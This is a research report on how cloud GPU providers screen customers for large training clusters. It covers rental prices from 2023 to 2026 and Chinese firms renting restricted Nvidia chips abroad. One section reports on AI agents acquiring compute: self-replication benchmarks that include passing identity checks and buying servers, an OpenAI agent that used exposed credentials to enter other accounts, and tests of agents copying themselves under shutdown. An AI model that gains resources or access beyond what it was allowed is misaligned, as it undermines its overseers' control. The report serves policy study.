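Providers have most of the relevant evidence. Their sales records might show how many requests for several thousand H100s they refused, and why. The argument would be much stronger if providers had turned away customers because of their owners or plans, even though those customers could pay, and if the customers had then failed to get the GPUs elsewhere. It would also help to know whether providers kept refusing such customers while hardware sat idle.

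Researchers could also test the argument directly by setting up a shell company and trying to order 3,250 H100s, with the agreement of senior managers at a few cloud companies but without the sales teams' knowledge. The argument would gain support at this scale if most teams found the real owner before signing. If most signed without asking who owned the company, it would be hard to maintain that negotiation screens for anything except ability to pay.

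The argument is weaker if any customer has obtained thousands of linked GPUs by hiding who owns it, or by going to a second provider after the first refused on safety grounds. A lack of known cases would prove little, because neither the customer nor the provider would have reason to publicize one. Deterrence is even harder to measure, since providers have no record of people who decided not to order because they would have to give their names.

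## 2024: the surplus of H100s and how access loosened

If scarcity kept unknown customers from renting large numbers of H100s, they should have had a much easier time in 2024. By that autumn, some owners had so few customers that they were renting out GPUs at a loss. Newcomers could rent hundreds of H100s for a week or two without dealing with a sales team. Access to clusters of tens of thousands changed much less.

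### How far prices fell

H100s rented for more than $8 an hour at the height of the shortage, according to *$2 H100s*, an October 2024 article by Cheah, who had co-founded a company that runs open models for customers. By the time he wrote, seven resale markets were offering H100s for less than $2 an hour. Customers who bid at auction for a few days or weeks on a small cluster could sometimes pay as little as $1.

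SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* comes with a price history in which the fall is less dramatic:

| Period | Composite index | On-demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | Not listed | $2.65–3.30 |
| First quarter of 2024 | $5.78 | Not listed | $2.50–3.10 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $3.90 | $2.20–2.50 |
| Third quarter of 2024 | $4.44 | $3.45 | $2.15–2.45 |
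| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $2.85–3.15 | $1.90–2.10 |

The composite index combines market prices with surveys of contract prices and gives hyperscalers extra weight. It fell by 41% over this period, while the price of a one-year contract fell by about a third.

Cheah's two figures are both plausible, but they describe different products. In 2023, desperate customers paid $8 an hour for GPUs at short notice, while the $2 H100s of 2024 were mostly small blocks of leftover capacity. Customers who could sign for a year paid about $3 even during the shortage. The surplus therefore made the most difference to those who couldn't commit for that long.

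The hyperscalers' prices stayed high. A reader commenting on Cheah's article in the newsletter Latent Space pointed out that AWS, Azure and Google Cloud still charged over $10 an hour on demand and over $4 on three-year terms. To get a cheap H100, a customer had to go to a neocloud or a reseller.

Companies that wanted to buy H100s also got them sooner. Tom's Hardware's *Buyers of Nvidia's highest-end H100 AI GPU are reportedly reselling them* reported a wait of three to four months in February 2024, down from a peak of eight to eleven months. In April, the head of Dell's Taiwanese business put the wait at eight to twelve weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's H100 AI GPU shortages ease as lead times drop*.

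### Why there were suddenly too many

TSMC was expanding the packaging process that had held up production in 2023, and planned to double its capacity between mid-2023 and the end of 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Wait times for Nvidia's AI GPUs eases to three to four months*. But a cluster also needs network cables, backup generators and space in a data center, and any of these can delay it. Evan Conrad, who runs the GPU marketplace SF Compute, said in a 2025 podcast interview, Latent Space's *SF Compute*, that such bottlenecks delayed many clusters in 2023, which then came online at about the same time. Buyers had also ordered more GPUs than they needed in the hope of getting enough, and some went out of business after the GPUs arrived.

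Many of the new clusters belonged to companies new to the market. Cheah estimated that an H100 rented out at $4.70 an hour paid for itself in less than 18 months, which attracted investors. He put the cost of installing and running one at $50,000 or more, excluding electricity and cooling. At that cost, renting it out at $2.85 an hour would earn the owner about 10% a year if it was never idle, and charging less than $1.65 would lose money. By March 2025, Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025), in *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System*, counted over 100 providers and called GPU rental "a buyers' market".

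Cheah thinks demand for medium-sized clusters also collapsed. Many start-ups had planned to train their own models, but then Meta and others released strong models that anyone could download. Fine-tuning one of these usually takes four servers or fewer, while training even a small language model from scratch takes at least 16. He estimated that fewer than 50 teams in the world wanted 16 or more H100 servers for training at any one time, and that there were more than 50 clusters of that size.

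Meanwhile, the largest developers were leaving rented clusters for bigger ones that they built themselves. Cheah says the clusters they left had about 1,000 servers and cost more than $50 million. But at his own estimate of $50,000 per GPU, $50 million would pay for only about 1,000 GPUs, or 125 servers. The difference matters because 1,000 servers, but not 125, could complete a 10²⁵ FLOP run in 90 days.

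Conrad disagrees about demand, which he thinks was higher than ever, but with supply growing faster. Patel and his co-authors also attribute the falling prices of 2024 mainly to rising H100 production and then, late in the year, to buyers turning their attention to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. The supply explanation fits better with reports from early 2024 that companies training large models still couldn't get enough GPUs. Cheah's account better explains why small and medium-sized clusters became so cheap.

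### The resale of reservations

Some of the cheapest H100s came from customers who had reserved too many. According to Cheah, providers in 2023 pushed start-ups to sign for three to five years at $4 an hour or more, typically paying 50% to 100% upfront. Once a start-up had trained its model or decided to fine-tune someone else's, it no longer needed the cluster but couldn't cancel the contract.

If such a company pays $4 an hour for each GPU, it loses $2 an hour by renting them out for $2, but $4 by leaving them idle. Any price above the small cost of finding a customer reduces the loss, so these sellers could undercut providers that had to earn back the cost of their hardware. Cheah lists Together AI, Runpod, Vast.ai and SF Compute among the companies that resold unused capacity.

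SF Compute had started as an AI laboratory that wanted to train music and audio models. It tried to rent a large cluster for one month, but every provider insisted on at least a year. The company signed for a year, intending to use one month and sublet the other 11. It owed about $500,000 every 30 days and had about $500,000 in the bank, so it would have gone bankrupt in any month when it failed to fill the cluster. It survived, began brokering other companies' clusters, and set up a market where owners and customers could trade GPU time directly.

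Conrad saw H100s on that market sell for just forty cents an hour because operators who had built clusters before signing up customers had to take whatever price they could get, according to Village Global's *Evan Conrad on the AI Compute Bubble*.

As in 2023, the owner of GPUs resold through an intermediary might not know who was using them. Together AI, for example, relied on servers from other clouds, such as Crusoe. A government that asked only the cluster owners who their customers were would have learned the names of the intermediaries but not of the users.

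### What changed for a new customer

**Contract length.** SF Compute's undated advertisement *A supercomputer built for startups* offered 1,024 linked H100s for one month at about $2.5 million. It said every other provider would require at least a year at that scale, for about $25 million. In July 2024, Lambda began offering clusters of 16 to 512 H100s for a minimum of one week, according to its website, or two weeks, according to its press release. On SF Compute's market, a customer could buy a single hour.

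These terms suited customers that most providers had little reason to want. Conrad's favorite customers are graduate students. He calls them the worst possible customers for an ordinary GPU cloud because they finish a project, graduate and stop paying.

Customers could request a Lambda cluster from the same web page they used to rent single servers. In the press release, Lambda's head of revenue described the service as "a self-serve model with no humans in the loop". Lambda also called it the first self-service offer of H100 clusters this large without a long contract. That claim is doubtful because AWS had been selling Capacity Blocks of up to 512 H100s since November 2023, although AWS customers needed a quota first.

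SF Compute's *It's a compute market* explains the procedure there, with examples dated June 2024. The customer signs up on the website, signs a services agreement, puts money into an account and then types an order, such as 64 H100s for 24 hours, up to a set price. Eric Jonas could have ordered his six hours on 64 GPUs this way for $960, at $2.50 per GPU-hour. But an order goes through only if someone will sell at that price. In one of the company's examples, a customer bids $1.50 for 1,024 H100s, hoping to "get lucky" if another customer's code isn't ready and that customer has to sell its time cheaply.

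Neither company's description of the process mentions asking customers what they plan to train. The companies may have made other checks, but a customer renting only a few hundred GPUs could apparently get them without explaining why.

In 2023, start-ups waited months for a cluster. Patel and his co-authors found that by March 2025, Nebius and Crusoe could often supply 128 GPUs within two days of a customer's first contact, including the time to sign a contract. Two days is enough to run a credit check, but probably not to trace the owners of an unfamiliar company.

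**Payment in advance.** Providers still wanted money upfront, but the sums were much smaller. Under the kind of contract Cheah describes from 2023, 512 H100s at $4 an hour each cost $53.8 million over three years, so a customer who paid half in advance needed $26.9 million. Renting the same number from Lambda for one week cost about $386,000. SemiAnalysis' contract prices assume a 25% prepayment, so deposits remained normal for longer rentals.

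Lambda's self-service clusters went up to 512 H100s. SF Compute's examples go up to 1,024, and Conrad said in 2025 that customers could get thousands for an hour. But 2,000 H100s provide only about 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP in an hour, and finding sellers for that many over several months would have been much harder.

It is unclear whether the hyperscalers changed their default quotas during the surplus. Tom's Hardware reported in February 2024 that it had become much easier to rent H100s from AWS, Google Cloud and Azure, but the only specific change it described was AWS's short reservations. AWS's default quota for H100 servers is 0 in 2026, so if the company raised it during the surplus, it later withdrew the increase. In January 2025, Microsoft was still automatically rejecting a start-up's requests for a single basic GPU machine.

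The hyperscalers had little reason to be more generous with new accounts, since a surplus of H100s didn't make a new customer more likely to pay. They also depended less on small customers than neoclouds did. In Sacra's *Lambda customer at Iambic Therapeutics on GPU infrastructure choices*, an undated interview, a customer said the large clouds charged much more than neoclouds and wanted bigger and longer contracts.

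CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, didn't loosen its terms much either. Patel and his co-authors found that it rarely accepted short rentals and mostly leased giant clusters to long-term tenants. Conrad thinks providers make the most money from GPUs this way, by selling for as long as possible to customers who won't default and ignoring everyone else. Lenders then charge the provider less interest because its income is more certain.

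### Small clusters and slow networks

Cheap H100s were often less suitable for large training runs than expensive ones. Large runs usually relied on InfiniBand, a fast type of network that Nvidia sells. Cheah noticed that Voltage Park, the provider that had undercut CoreWeave in 2023, was charging more for servers with InfiniBand than for servers with ordinary Ethernet. The cheaper servers were fine for running finished models. He expected large clusters to keep costing at least $2.90 per GPU-hour because customers who needed them had no alternative.

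Patel and Nishball (2024) found in *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* that some neoclouds had installed four network cards in each server instead of the usual eight, which halved the network speed. Price was not a reliable guide to network speed. Google Cloud's H100 servers also had half the usual speed at the time, and well-tuned Ethernet could come close to InfiniBand. But tuning Ethernet takes skilled engineers, whom a small customer might not have.

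Neoclouds were mostly building clusters of 2,048 GPUs or fewer, commonly 256, 512, 1,024 or 2,048. Larger clusters are also harder to keep running. Patel and Nishball report that even a top operator can expect about one failure a week in a cluster of 512 H100s. At the same rate, a cluster of 32,500 would have one roughly every two and a half hours, and each failure can interrupt the whole job until someone restarts or replaces the server. Many neoclouds didn't test their hardware thoroughly before handing it over, which made failures more frequent.

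Some neoclouds also sold idle GPUs at a discount but could take them back, typically with seven days' notice, if another customer offered more. This arrangement would be acceptable for a one-week experiment but risky for a run of several months.

### Which training runs came within reach

Suppose a customer rents 512 H100s for one week, which is 168 hours:

512 × 168 = 86,016 GPU-hours.

A week on the cluster costs about $688,000 at $8 per GPU-hour and about $172,000 at $2. With the usual assumption of 40% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, the cluster performs about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP in that week. The table compares this with larger runs.

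| Size of run | GPU-hours | Cost at $8 | Cost at $2 | Time on 512 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP | 86,016 | $688,000 | $172,000 | 1 week |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.7 million | $5.6 million | $1.4 million | 8 weeks |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 7 million | $56 million | $14 million | 19 months |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 70 million | $562 million | $140 million | Almost 16 years |

The one-week run became available to almost anyone who could pay for it. Lambda charged more than twice the $2 price, but customers didn't have to bid for leftover time. Customers could also do a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, because the 1,024 H100s that SF Compute offered for a month could perform slightly more than that. A little-known team with $2.5 million could therefore do a training run that, by SF Compute's account, would otherwise have required a contract for ten times as much.

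Fine-tuning also became accessible, which may have mattered more. The largest version of Llama 3, Meta's open model, took roughly 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, judging by a comparison in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025). Cheah considered it comparable to GPT-4. If fine-tuning it took 1% of the original training compute, 512 H100s could do it in about four weeks, for about $700,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. An unknown customer could therefore start from one of the best models of 2024 without a frontier-scale cluster.

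A new customer planning a run of 10²⁵ FLOP still needed a contract, but a much less demanding one. At the end of 2024, renting 1,024 H100s for one year cost about $17.9 million at $2 an hour each. A 25% deposit would have been $4.5 million, and the run would have taken 286 days. A start-up with enough money but no reputation could probably have found a provider, because most neoclouds were competing for the same customers. The provider would have checked the start-up's finances, but with idle GPUs it had little incentive to ask about much else. To finish in 90 days, the start-up would have needed 3,250 H100s, more than most neoclouds had in one cluster.

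The surplus did much less for anyone who wanted to train at 10²⁶ FLOP. Patel, Chen and Nishball knew of only five providers that could reliably operate clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs: CoreWeave, Azure, Oracle, AWS and Google Cloud. That supports the assumption by Seferis and Fist that fewer than ten companies could host a frontier run, even though the total number of providers had passed 100. CoreWeave had the least interest in short rentals, and the other four charged the highest prices. All five also had large customers of their own to serve. TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s H100 AI Chip No Longer Out of Reach* (2024) cites a forecast that Microsoft, Google, AWS and Meta would account for over 60% of the year's demand for high-end AI servers.

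A 10²⁶ run would also have cost more than the table suggests. At $2.90 an hour, Cheah's minimum for large clusters, the price is about $204 million. Patel, Nishball and Xie thought any provider that hosted a run of this size "should have a robust idea of who that customer is". They were stating an expectation, not reporting what providers did, but it seems very unlikely that a stranger could spend $204 million without at least a credit check. At $0.40 an hour the same run would have cost only $28 million, but the operators selling H100s at that price almost certainly didn't have 32,500 of them in one cluster.

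## 2023 to 2026: customers that obtained large clusters despite the limits

Several Chinese companies have rented enough Nvidia chips for a 10²⁵ FLOP training run, and at least one planned to rent enough for 10²⁶. US export rules barred Nvidia from shipping those chips to China, but until November 2026 Chinese customers could legally use them in other countries. In most of these cases the provider knew who the customer was and rented to it anyway.

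### Chinese tenders for US cloud services

Reuters reviewed more than 50 purchasing tenders that Chinese universities and state institutes published in the year to August 2024, and found at least 11 Chinese entities that had sought restricted US chips, AI models or cloud services. Four of these entities named AWS as the provider but went through Chinese intermediaries, according to the Reuters story, which VOA carried as *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud, rivals to access US chips, AI*.

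The AWS purchases were small. In March 2024 Shenzhen University paid 200,000 yuan, about $28,000, for an account with access to H100s and A100s (the H100's predecessor, about a third as fast). At $10 an hour, roughly what the large clouds charged on demand that year, that sum would buy 2,800 hours on one H100, or about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP. This is 1/2,500 of the compute for a 10²⁵ FLOP training run.

A vocational college in Fujian paid 85,000 yuan in August 2023 for an AWS account that would give it access to clusters of over 4,000 A100s, according to Reuters' *List of Chinese entities who have turned to the cloud*. Even at $1 an hour each, that would have paid for 4,000 A100s for only about three hours. AWS disputes the account, saying that the tender was mostly for skills training and that the small cloud portion used no restricted chips.

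In March 2024 an institute of the University of Science and Technology of China made a much larger request, to rent 500 servers with eight A100s each. A computing center in Hefei won the contract, but Reuters couldn't find out which cloud company supplied the servers, so it is unclear whether a US provider was involved. Those 4,000 A100s could do about 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days and would reach 10²⁵ in less than eight months. In May, after the deal, the US government put the university on its Entity List of organizations that need a license to receive American technology, partly for quantum computing work that could help China's military.

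Other buyers wanted only a few servers. A department of the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen rented one server with eight A100s for four months and paid 196,000 yuan, or about $1.17 per GPU-hour. If that price is typical, Chinese customers didn't have to pay much extra for chips that Nvidia couldn't ship to them.

These rentals were lawful because US rules at the time covered exports and transfers of hardware, software and technology, but not remote use. AWS said it complied with all applicable laws. Two former executives told Reuters that Amazon had sales teams dedicated to Chinese customers, in China and abroad, so the company evidently wanted their business.

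### Blackwell chips in Indonesia, Malaysia and Australia

INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health care, got access to a far larger cluster. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation of the deal. The Indonesian telecommunications company Indosat bought 32 racks of GB200s, with 72 GPUs in each, for about $100 million and installed them in Jakarta by October 2025 for INF Tech to use. Indosat went ahead with the purchase only after the server maker Aivres had found INF Tech as a customer and the start-up had signed a contract.

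Lawyers consider the deal legal because neither company was on the Entity List. According to Tom's Hardware, the AI Diffusion Rule would have prevented it. The rule would at least have required a license, because the GPUs are equivalent to about 5,200 H100s by the CSIS conversion. That is three times what a buyer in a capped country could have imported without a license.

ByteDance has made larger plans in Malaysia. It has leased H100s there since February 2025 from Aolani Cloud, founded in late 2023. Aolani then planned to add 36,000 B200s for ByteDance, worth around $2.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. The article, also based on Wall Street Journal reporting, says ByteDance has made initial payments but does not report that the cluster is finished.

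Tencent, the owner of WeChat, rented Blackwell chips from Datasection, a Japanese company. Wccftech quotes a Financial Times report that Datasection had more than $1.2 billion in contracts with one large customer for much of its stock of 15,000 Blackwell chips. People familiar with the deal identified the customer as Tencent, which dealt with Datasection through a third party. Datasection also ordered 10,000 B300s for a cluster in Sydney. *Inventec wins Datasection server deal to supply first B300 AI supercluster*, by Lee and Chen, describes that cluster's customer only as "one of the world's largest cloud service providers", which fits Tencent. Tencent's rental from Datasection didn't violate the rules then in force, according to the OECD incident database entry *Tencent Circumvents US Export Controls to Access Nvidia Blackwell AI Chips* (2025).

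The table estimates how much training each cluster could do, using the CSIS conversion for Blackwell chips and the usual 40% utilization.

| Customer | Provider | Chips | Date | Reported value | Most computation in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University institute in Suzhou | Unnamed, through a computing center in Hefei | 4,000 A100s | March–April 2024 | Not given | 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| INF Tech | Indosat, Indonesia | 2,304 GB200 GPUs | October 2025 | $100 million for the servers | 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
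| Tencent | Datasection, Japan | Much of 15,000 Blackwell GPUs | Reported December 2025 | Over $1.2 billion in contracts | Up to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| ByteDance | Aolani Cloud, Malaysia | 36,000 B200s | Planned | $2.5 billion for the cluster | 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

Tencent's figure is a generous upper limit, because it assumes that the company had all 15,000 chips and could use them as one cluster. A large cluster also does not show that the customer trained a large model. ByteDance reportedly wanted its GPUs for research and development, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could also use them to run finished models.

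Egan and Heim argued that providers know about their largest customers before training starts, and the INF Tech case supports this. Indosat knew who its customer was before it owned the chips, but apparently saw no reason to refuse. Its chief executive said that all foreign customers, whether American or Chinese, go through the same regulation: "If it clears all the regulations, we support it." Nvidia says its field operations, finance and compliance teams check every cloud partner before it can receive chips. Those checks cover the cloud company, and Nvidia did not object to ByteDance as the user as long as the cluster complied with export rules.

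Some of these deals also reversed the usual relationship, because the provider depended on the customer. A hyperscaler can turn away a start-up and lose little revenue. Aolani had about $100 million of hardware when it planned a $2.5 billion cluster for ByteDance, so its expansion depended on that one customer. A provider in that position is unlikely to ask questions that could end the deal.

A customer can also train a model in a foreign data center and bring it back to its own country. The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data to build AI models in data centers there, and planned to bring the models back to China. Malaysia's government was trying to verify the report (Fortune, 2025).

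All of these rentals came before the US rule of November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule as requiring a license for chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a neocloud registered in Singapore, is a more disputed case. It separated from a Chinese gaming company in 2023 and set up a Malaysian subsidiary, which soon bought nearly $2 billion worth of Nvidia's most advanced products, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. That sum would have bought about 43,000 H100s at Pascal's 2023 price for complete servers, more than a 10²⁶ FLOP run needs. But the chips went to several data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia, so they probably didn't form a single cluster.

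Megaspeed bought its chips, so no cloud provider's quota applied to it. Nvidia and the server makers were the companies that could have stopped it. Most of the chips came from the US branch of a Chinese company that the US government had already sanctioned for supplying technology to the Chinese military. Reporters who visited Megaspeed's Singapore office on a weekday found two employees. A supplier had at least as much reason to ask who the final users were as a bank would probably have to ask for an explanation before lending such a company $2 billion.

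Megaspeed's rental business looks lawful. Its data centers appear to serve customers in China remotely, and Thairath Online names Alibaba as a major client. US rules permitted Chinese companies to rent chips outside China, although the New York Times notes that such an arrangement could be unlawful if Megaspeed was acting on behalf of a Chinese company. Some of the chips are also suspected of having ended up in China, which would have been illegal without a license. Nvidia has repeatedly said it found no evidence of this.

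On December 8, 2026, the Justice Department announced an expanded indictment against three people in a case that began in March with employees of the server maker Super Micro Computer. Prosecutors allege that the defendants diverted Nvidia servers to China on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, some with ties to the Chinese military, and that one defendant used his companies to conceal who the orders were for. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that one defendant is awaiting trial and the other two are at large, so no court has tested these allegations.

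If they are true, the sellers accepted orders without learning who the real buyer was. That would be strong evidence that large deals do not force customers to identify themselves, at least for companies that buy servers instead of renting them.

### What a start-up trained on 512 GPUs

Prime Intellect is a better example of a newcomer than ByteDance or Tencent, which are famous companies that any provider would expect to pay. The start-up had trained INTELLECT-1 on computers linked over the internet. For INTELLECT-3, it used a single cluster of 512 H200s in 64 servers for two months (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025, *INTELLECT-3*). It presumably rented the cluster, since it brokers GPU time from other providers.

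The team started with GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and fine-tuned it on worked examples. It then used reinforcement learning to train the model on problems in mathematics, programming and other subjects, with automatic checks of its answers. The resulting model scored 88.0% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and did better than Z.ai's own finished version on a programming benchmark.

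An H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same speed in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilization over 60 days, or 5,184,000 seconds, the cluster could have done

512 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.40 × 5,184,000 ≈ 1.05 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The real total was probably lower, because in reinforcement learning many of the GPUs are generating answers, which uses their arithmetic units less efficiently. The two months also included trial runs. At the October 2026 neocloud price for H100s, 737,000 GPU-hours would cost about $2 million.

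The same cluster could also have trained a model of this size from the beginning. INTELLECT-3 has 106 billion parameters but uses only 12 billion of them for each token, a word or piece of a word. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token. With an assumed 20 trillion tokens of text, that comes to

6 × 12 × 10⁹ × 20 × 10¹² ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

or about 82 days on 512 H200s.

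INTELLECT-3's cluster would fit in a single AWS Capacity Block, so a customer with a few million dollars and an approved quota could do a similar project without negotiating a long contract. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP would take about ten times as much computation. New developers have also obtained clusters large enough for that, but the best-known example, Inflection, had Microsoft and Nvidia as investors.

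### AI agents that try to get computing

An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, could also try to rent servers. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether models can do this with RepliBench, a benchmark of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. These skills include passing identity checks for financial services and buying computing power from a cloud provider.

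On 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The leading models did best at obtaining money and computing power and worse at installing themselves on new machines and keeping access to them. The institute had seen no evidence of models spontaneously trying to copy themselves.

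These results suggest that simple account checks wouldn't reliably stop a capable agent, and models have improved a great deal since 2025. But the tests simplified the real tasks, and the institute warns that a model that passes them might fail in practice. The tests provide even less evidence about large clusters. An agent that opened a new AWS account would start with an H100 quota of zero and no billing history. It could write a convincing quota request, since AWS's site for start-ups offers instructions that let an AI assistant help with one. It would still have to pay, and for thousands of GPUs it would probably have to deal with a sales team.

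An AI agent that already works inside someone's account doesn't face the checks on new customers. In May 2026, an agent whose operator wanted to scan a hobbyists' computer network started five large AWS servers, none with GPUs, and ran up a $6,531 bill in 24 hours. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) reports that nobody had set a spending limit or required a person to approve the servers. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894.

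The five servers had 240 vCPUs in total, so if they ran at the same time in one region, the operator's quota must have been at least 240. The default of 5 vCPUs that AWS lists for some new accounts would have kept the agent from launching even the first server. Quotas may therefore be more useful for limiting an agent's mistakes than for stopping a determined customer. Limiting mistakes is close to their original purpose of preventing surprise bills.

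In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an experimental agent had used exposed credentials to get into other people's online accounts (Lacsina, *OpenAI says rogue AI agent accessed more services after Hugging Face incident*). A provider that checks customers only when they sign up or ask for more quota wouldn't notice that an agent had started using a customer's account.

Researchers have also begun to test agents under resource limits. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment in which an automated process repeatedly shuts down parts of a service that an agent is supposed to keep running. The researchers wanted to know whether the agent would copy itself to other machines in response. Their concerns included agents that disregard resource quotas, but such a test involves machines an agent can already reach, not a provider's decision about a new customer.

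### Refusals and why they rarely become public

Zhejiang Lab, a Chinese state-run research institute, planned in April 2024 to spend 184,000 yuan (about $26,000) on AWS because Alibaba couldn't supply enough computing for its language model. It told Reuters that it hadn't gone through with the purchase, but wouldn't say why. AWS or an intermediary may have refused, but for such a small purchase a mundane reason is more likely, such as the institute finding another supplier or changing its plans.

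A clearer case of a company refusing customers it could legally serve involves AI models rather than chips. Anthropic told Reuters that it didn't allow anyone in China to use its Claude models, and AWS said the restriction also applied to customers who used Claude through its cloud. The restriction was a formal term of Anthropic's license agreement, but it may not have been very effective. In April 2024, a state-backed Chinese center for chip-design software said in a tender that it had spent 600,000 yuan (about $84,000) on an overseas AWS account for access to Claude 3. After Reuters asked Amazon about its marketing in China, Amazon removed several promotional posts, including one that named a Chinese gaming company as a Claude user.

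Tencent and ByteDance may also have been refused by large providers before they turned to smaller ones. Their largest known deals were with little-known companies in Japan and Malaysia, not with AWS or Microsoft. But they may have chosen those companies for their prices, priority access to new chips or discretion. Amazon also has sales teams for Chinese customers, which makes a general policy of refusal unlikely.

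A provider has little reason to announce that it refused a customer. Doing so would reveal a sales negotiation that both sides expected to stay private, and the customer might sue if the suspicion was wrong. A customer with something to hide won't complain in public either. Most people who do complain wanted one or two GPUs for harmless projects, which is why Google's forum is full of them. Successful rentals leave more evidence, and journalists found the Chinese cases through tender documents, trade records and people who knew about the contracts.

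The number of known successes is weak evidence of how often providers refuse. If 20 companies with undisclosed owners each ask for several thousand GPUs, all of them succeed, and journalists discover a quarter of the deals, the public learns of five. If 80 such companies ask and providers refuse 60 of them, 20 still succeed, and the public would again learn of five if journalists discovered the same share.

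Some customers may also have obtained large clusters without being discovered. INF Tech signed its contract in its own name, and neither it nor Indosat was breaking the law, so many people could know about the deal without much risk to anyone. A customer that concealed its owner from the provider would be more careful, and journalists would be less likely to find out. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent lawful rentals by established companies relative to rentals by the customers a safety screen would most need to stop.

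## 2025 and 2026: the shortage returns, then prices begin to fall

H100 rents kept falling for most of 2025. A one-year contract cost $1.90 to $2.10 per GPU-hour at the end of 2024 and $1.70 by October 2025, according to SemiAnalysis. AWS cut its prices for H100s and several other Nvidia GPUs by up to 45% in June 2025. The one-year price then rose to $2.35 by March 2026, and customers could hardly find H100s to rent for any length of time. Most observers had expected rents to keep falling as providers installed Blackwell chips, which deliver more computing for the money. The shortage lasted into the autumn, and in November some prices began to fall again.

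### Why the GPUs ran out again

Much of the new demand came from AI agents. Programs such as Anthropic's Claude Code work through long tasks on their own and use far more computing than a chatbot answering a question. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, March 2026) said that Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown by $6 billion in February and would have grown more with more computing capacity. Image and video generators and open models also needed GPUs.

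In 2023 TSMC had spare processor lines but too little packaging capacity. In 2026 its most advanced processor lines were also full, and memory was scarce. SemiAnalysis expected contract prices for some kinds of memory to reach four or five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised prices by more than their costs had risen, which led some cloud companies to delay or abandon new clusters.

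Estimates of how much H100 rents had risen by the spring vary. In SemiAnalysis' data, contract prices rose 38% in five months. The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI* put the rise at about 30% since November, and Chinese sources cited in TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* put it at 20% to 30% since October. AWS raised the price of its Capacity Blocks by about 15% in January 2026.

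### Asking prices, completed rentals and contracts

Providers rarely change their on-demand prices, so in a shortage the GPUs sell out before the price moves. An index of asking prices can stay flat even when nobody can rent a GPU. An index of completed rentals shows what customers paid, but not how many others couldn't find a GPU to rent. Most GPU time is sold under contracts of six months or more, and buyers and sellers seldom publish those prices.

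| Kind of price | Date | H100 | H200 | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-year contract | October 2025 | $1.70 | – | – | – |
| One-year contract | March 2026 | $2.35 | – | – | – |
| Median asking price | August 2026 | $3.38 | $4.47 | $6.22 | $7.98 |
| Median asking price | Mid-October 2026 | $3.53 | – | – | – |
| Completed rentals, Ornn index | September 7, 2026 | $3.28 | $4.56 | $6.75 | – |
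| Completed rentals, neocloud index | October 16, 2026 | $2.74 | – | – | – |
| Completed rentals, Ornn index | Late November 2026 | – | $6.53 | $9.07 | $10.87 |
| Completed rentals, Ornn index | Early December 2026 | – | – | $8.92 | – |

The August asking prices come from Akash Network, a marketplace for computing. The H100 price from Ornn, a trading platform for GPU time, rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to September 7, according to 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. The price moved between about $2.50 and more than $3 during those 30 days, so the size of the increase depends a good deal on the dates compared.

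EconoTimes reported that the neocloud index had risen by only 4.6% in the 30 days to October 16, which implies a price of about $2.62 in mid-September. H100 rents may have dropped quickly after Ornn's reading, but the two indexes probably also cover different deals.

The GPU-hours for a 10²⁵ FLOP run would have cost about $12 million at the one-year contract price of October 2025 and $23 million at Ornn's price in September 2026.

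### Who got the capacity

In April 2026 SemiAnalysis reported that on-demand GPUs of every type were sold out. Customers kept their on-demand servers running, even after price increases, because they might not get them back. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s, the number Eric Jonas had wanted in 2023, half the providers it asked had none. Some of the largest neoclouds had stopped renting out single servers.

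Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September, so a newcomer couldn't simply wait for the next data center to open. Older chips didn't return to the market either, because customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier, some of them until 2028. On AWS, customers competed to pay $14 an hour for a B200 on interruptible Spot servers, more than the $12.36 AWS lists for one in a Capacity Block.

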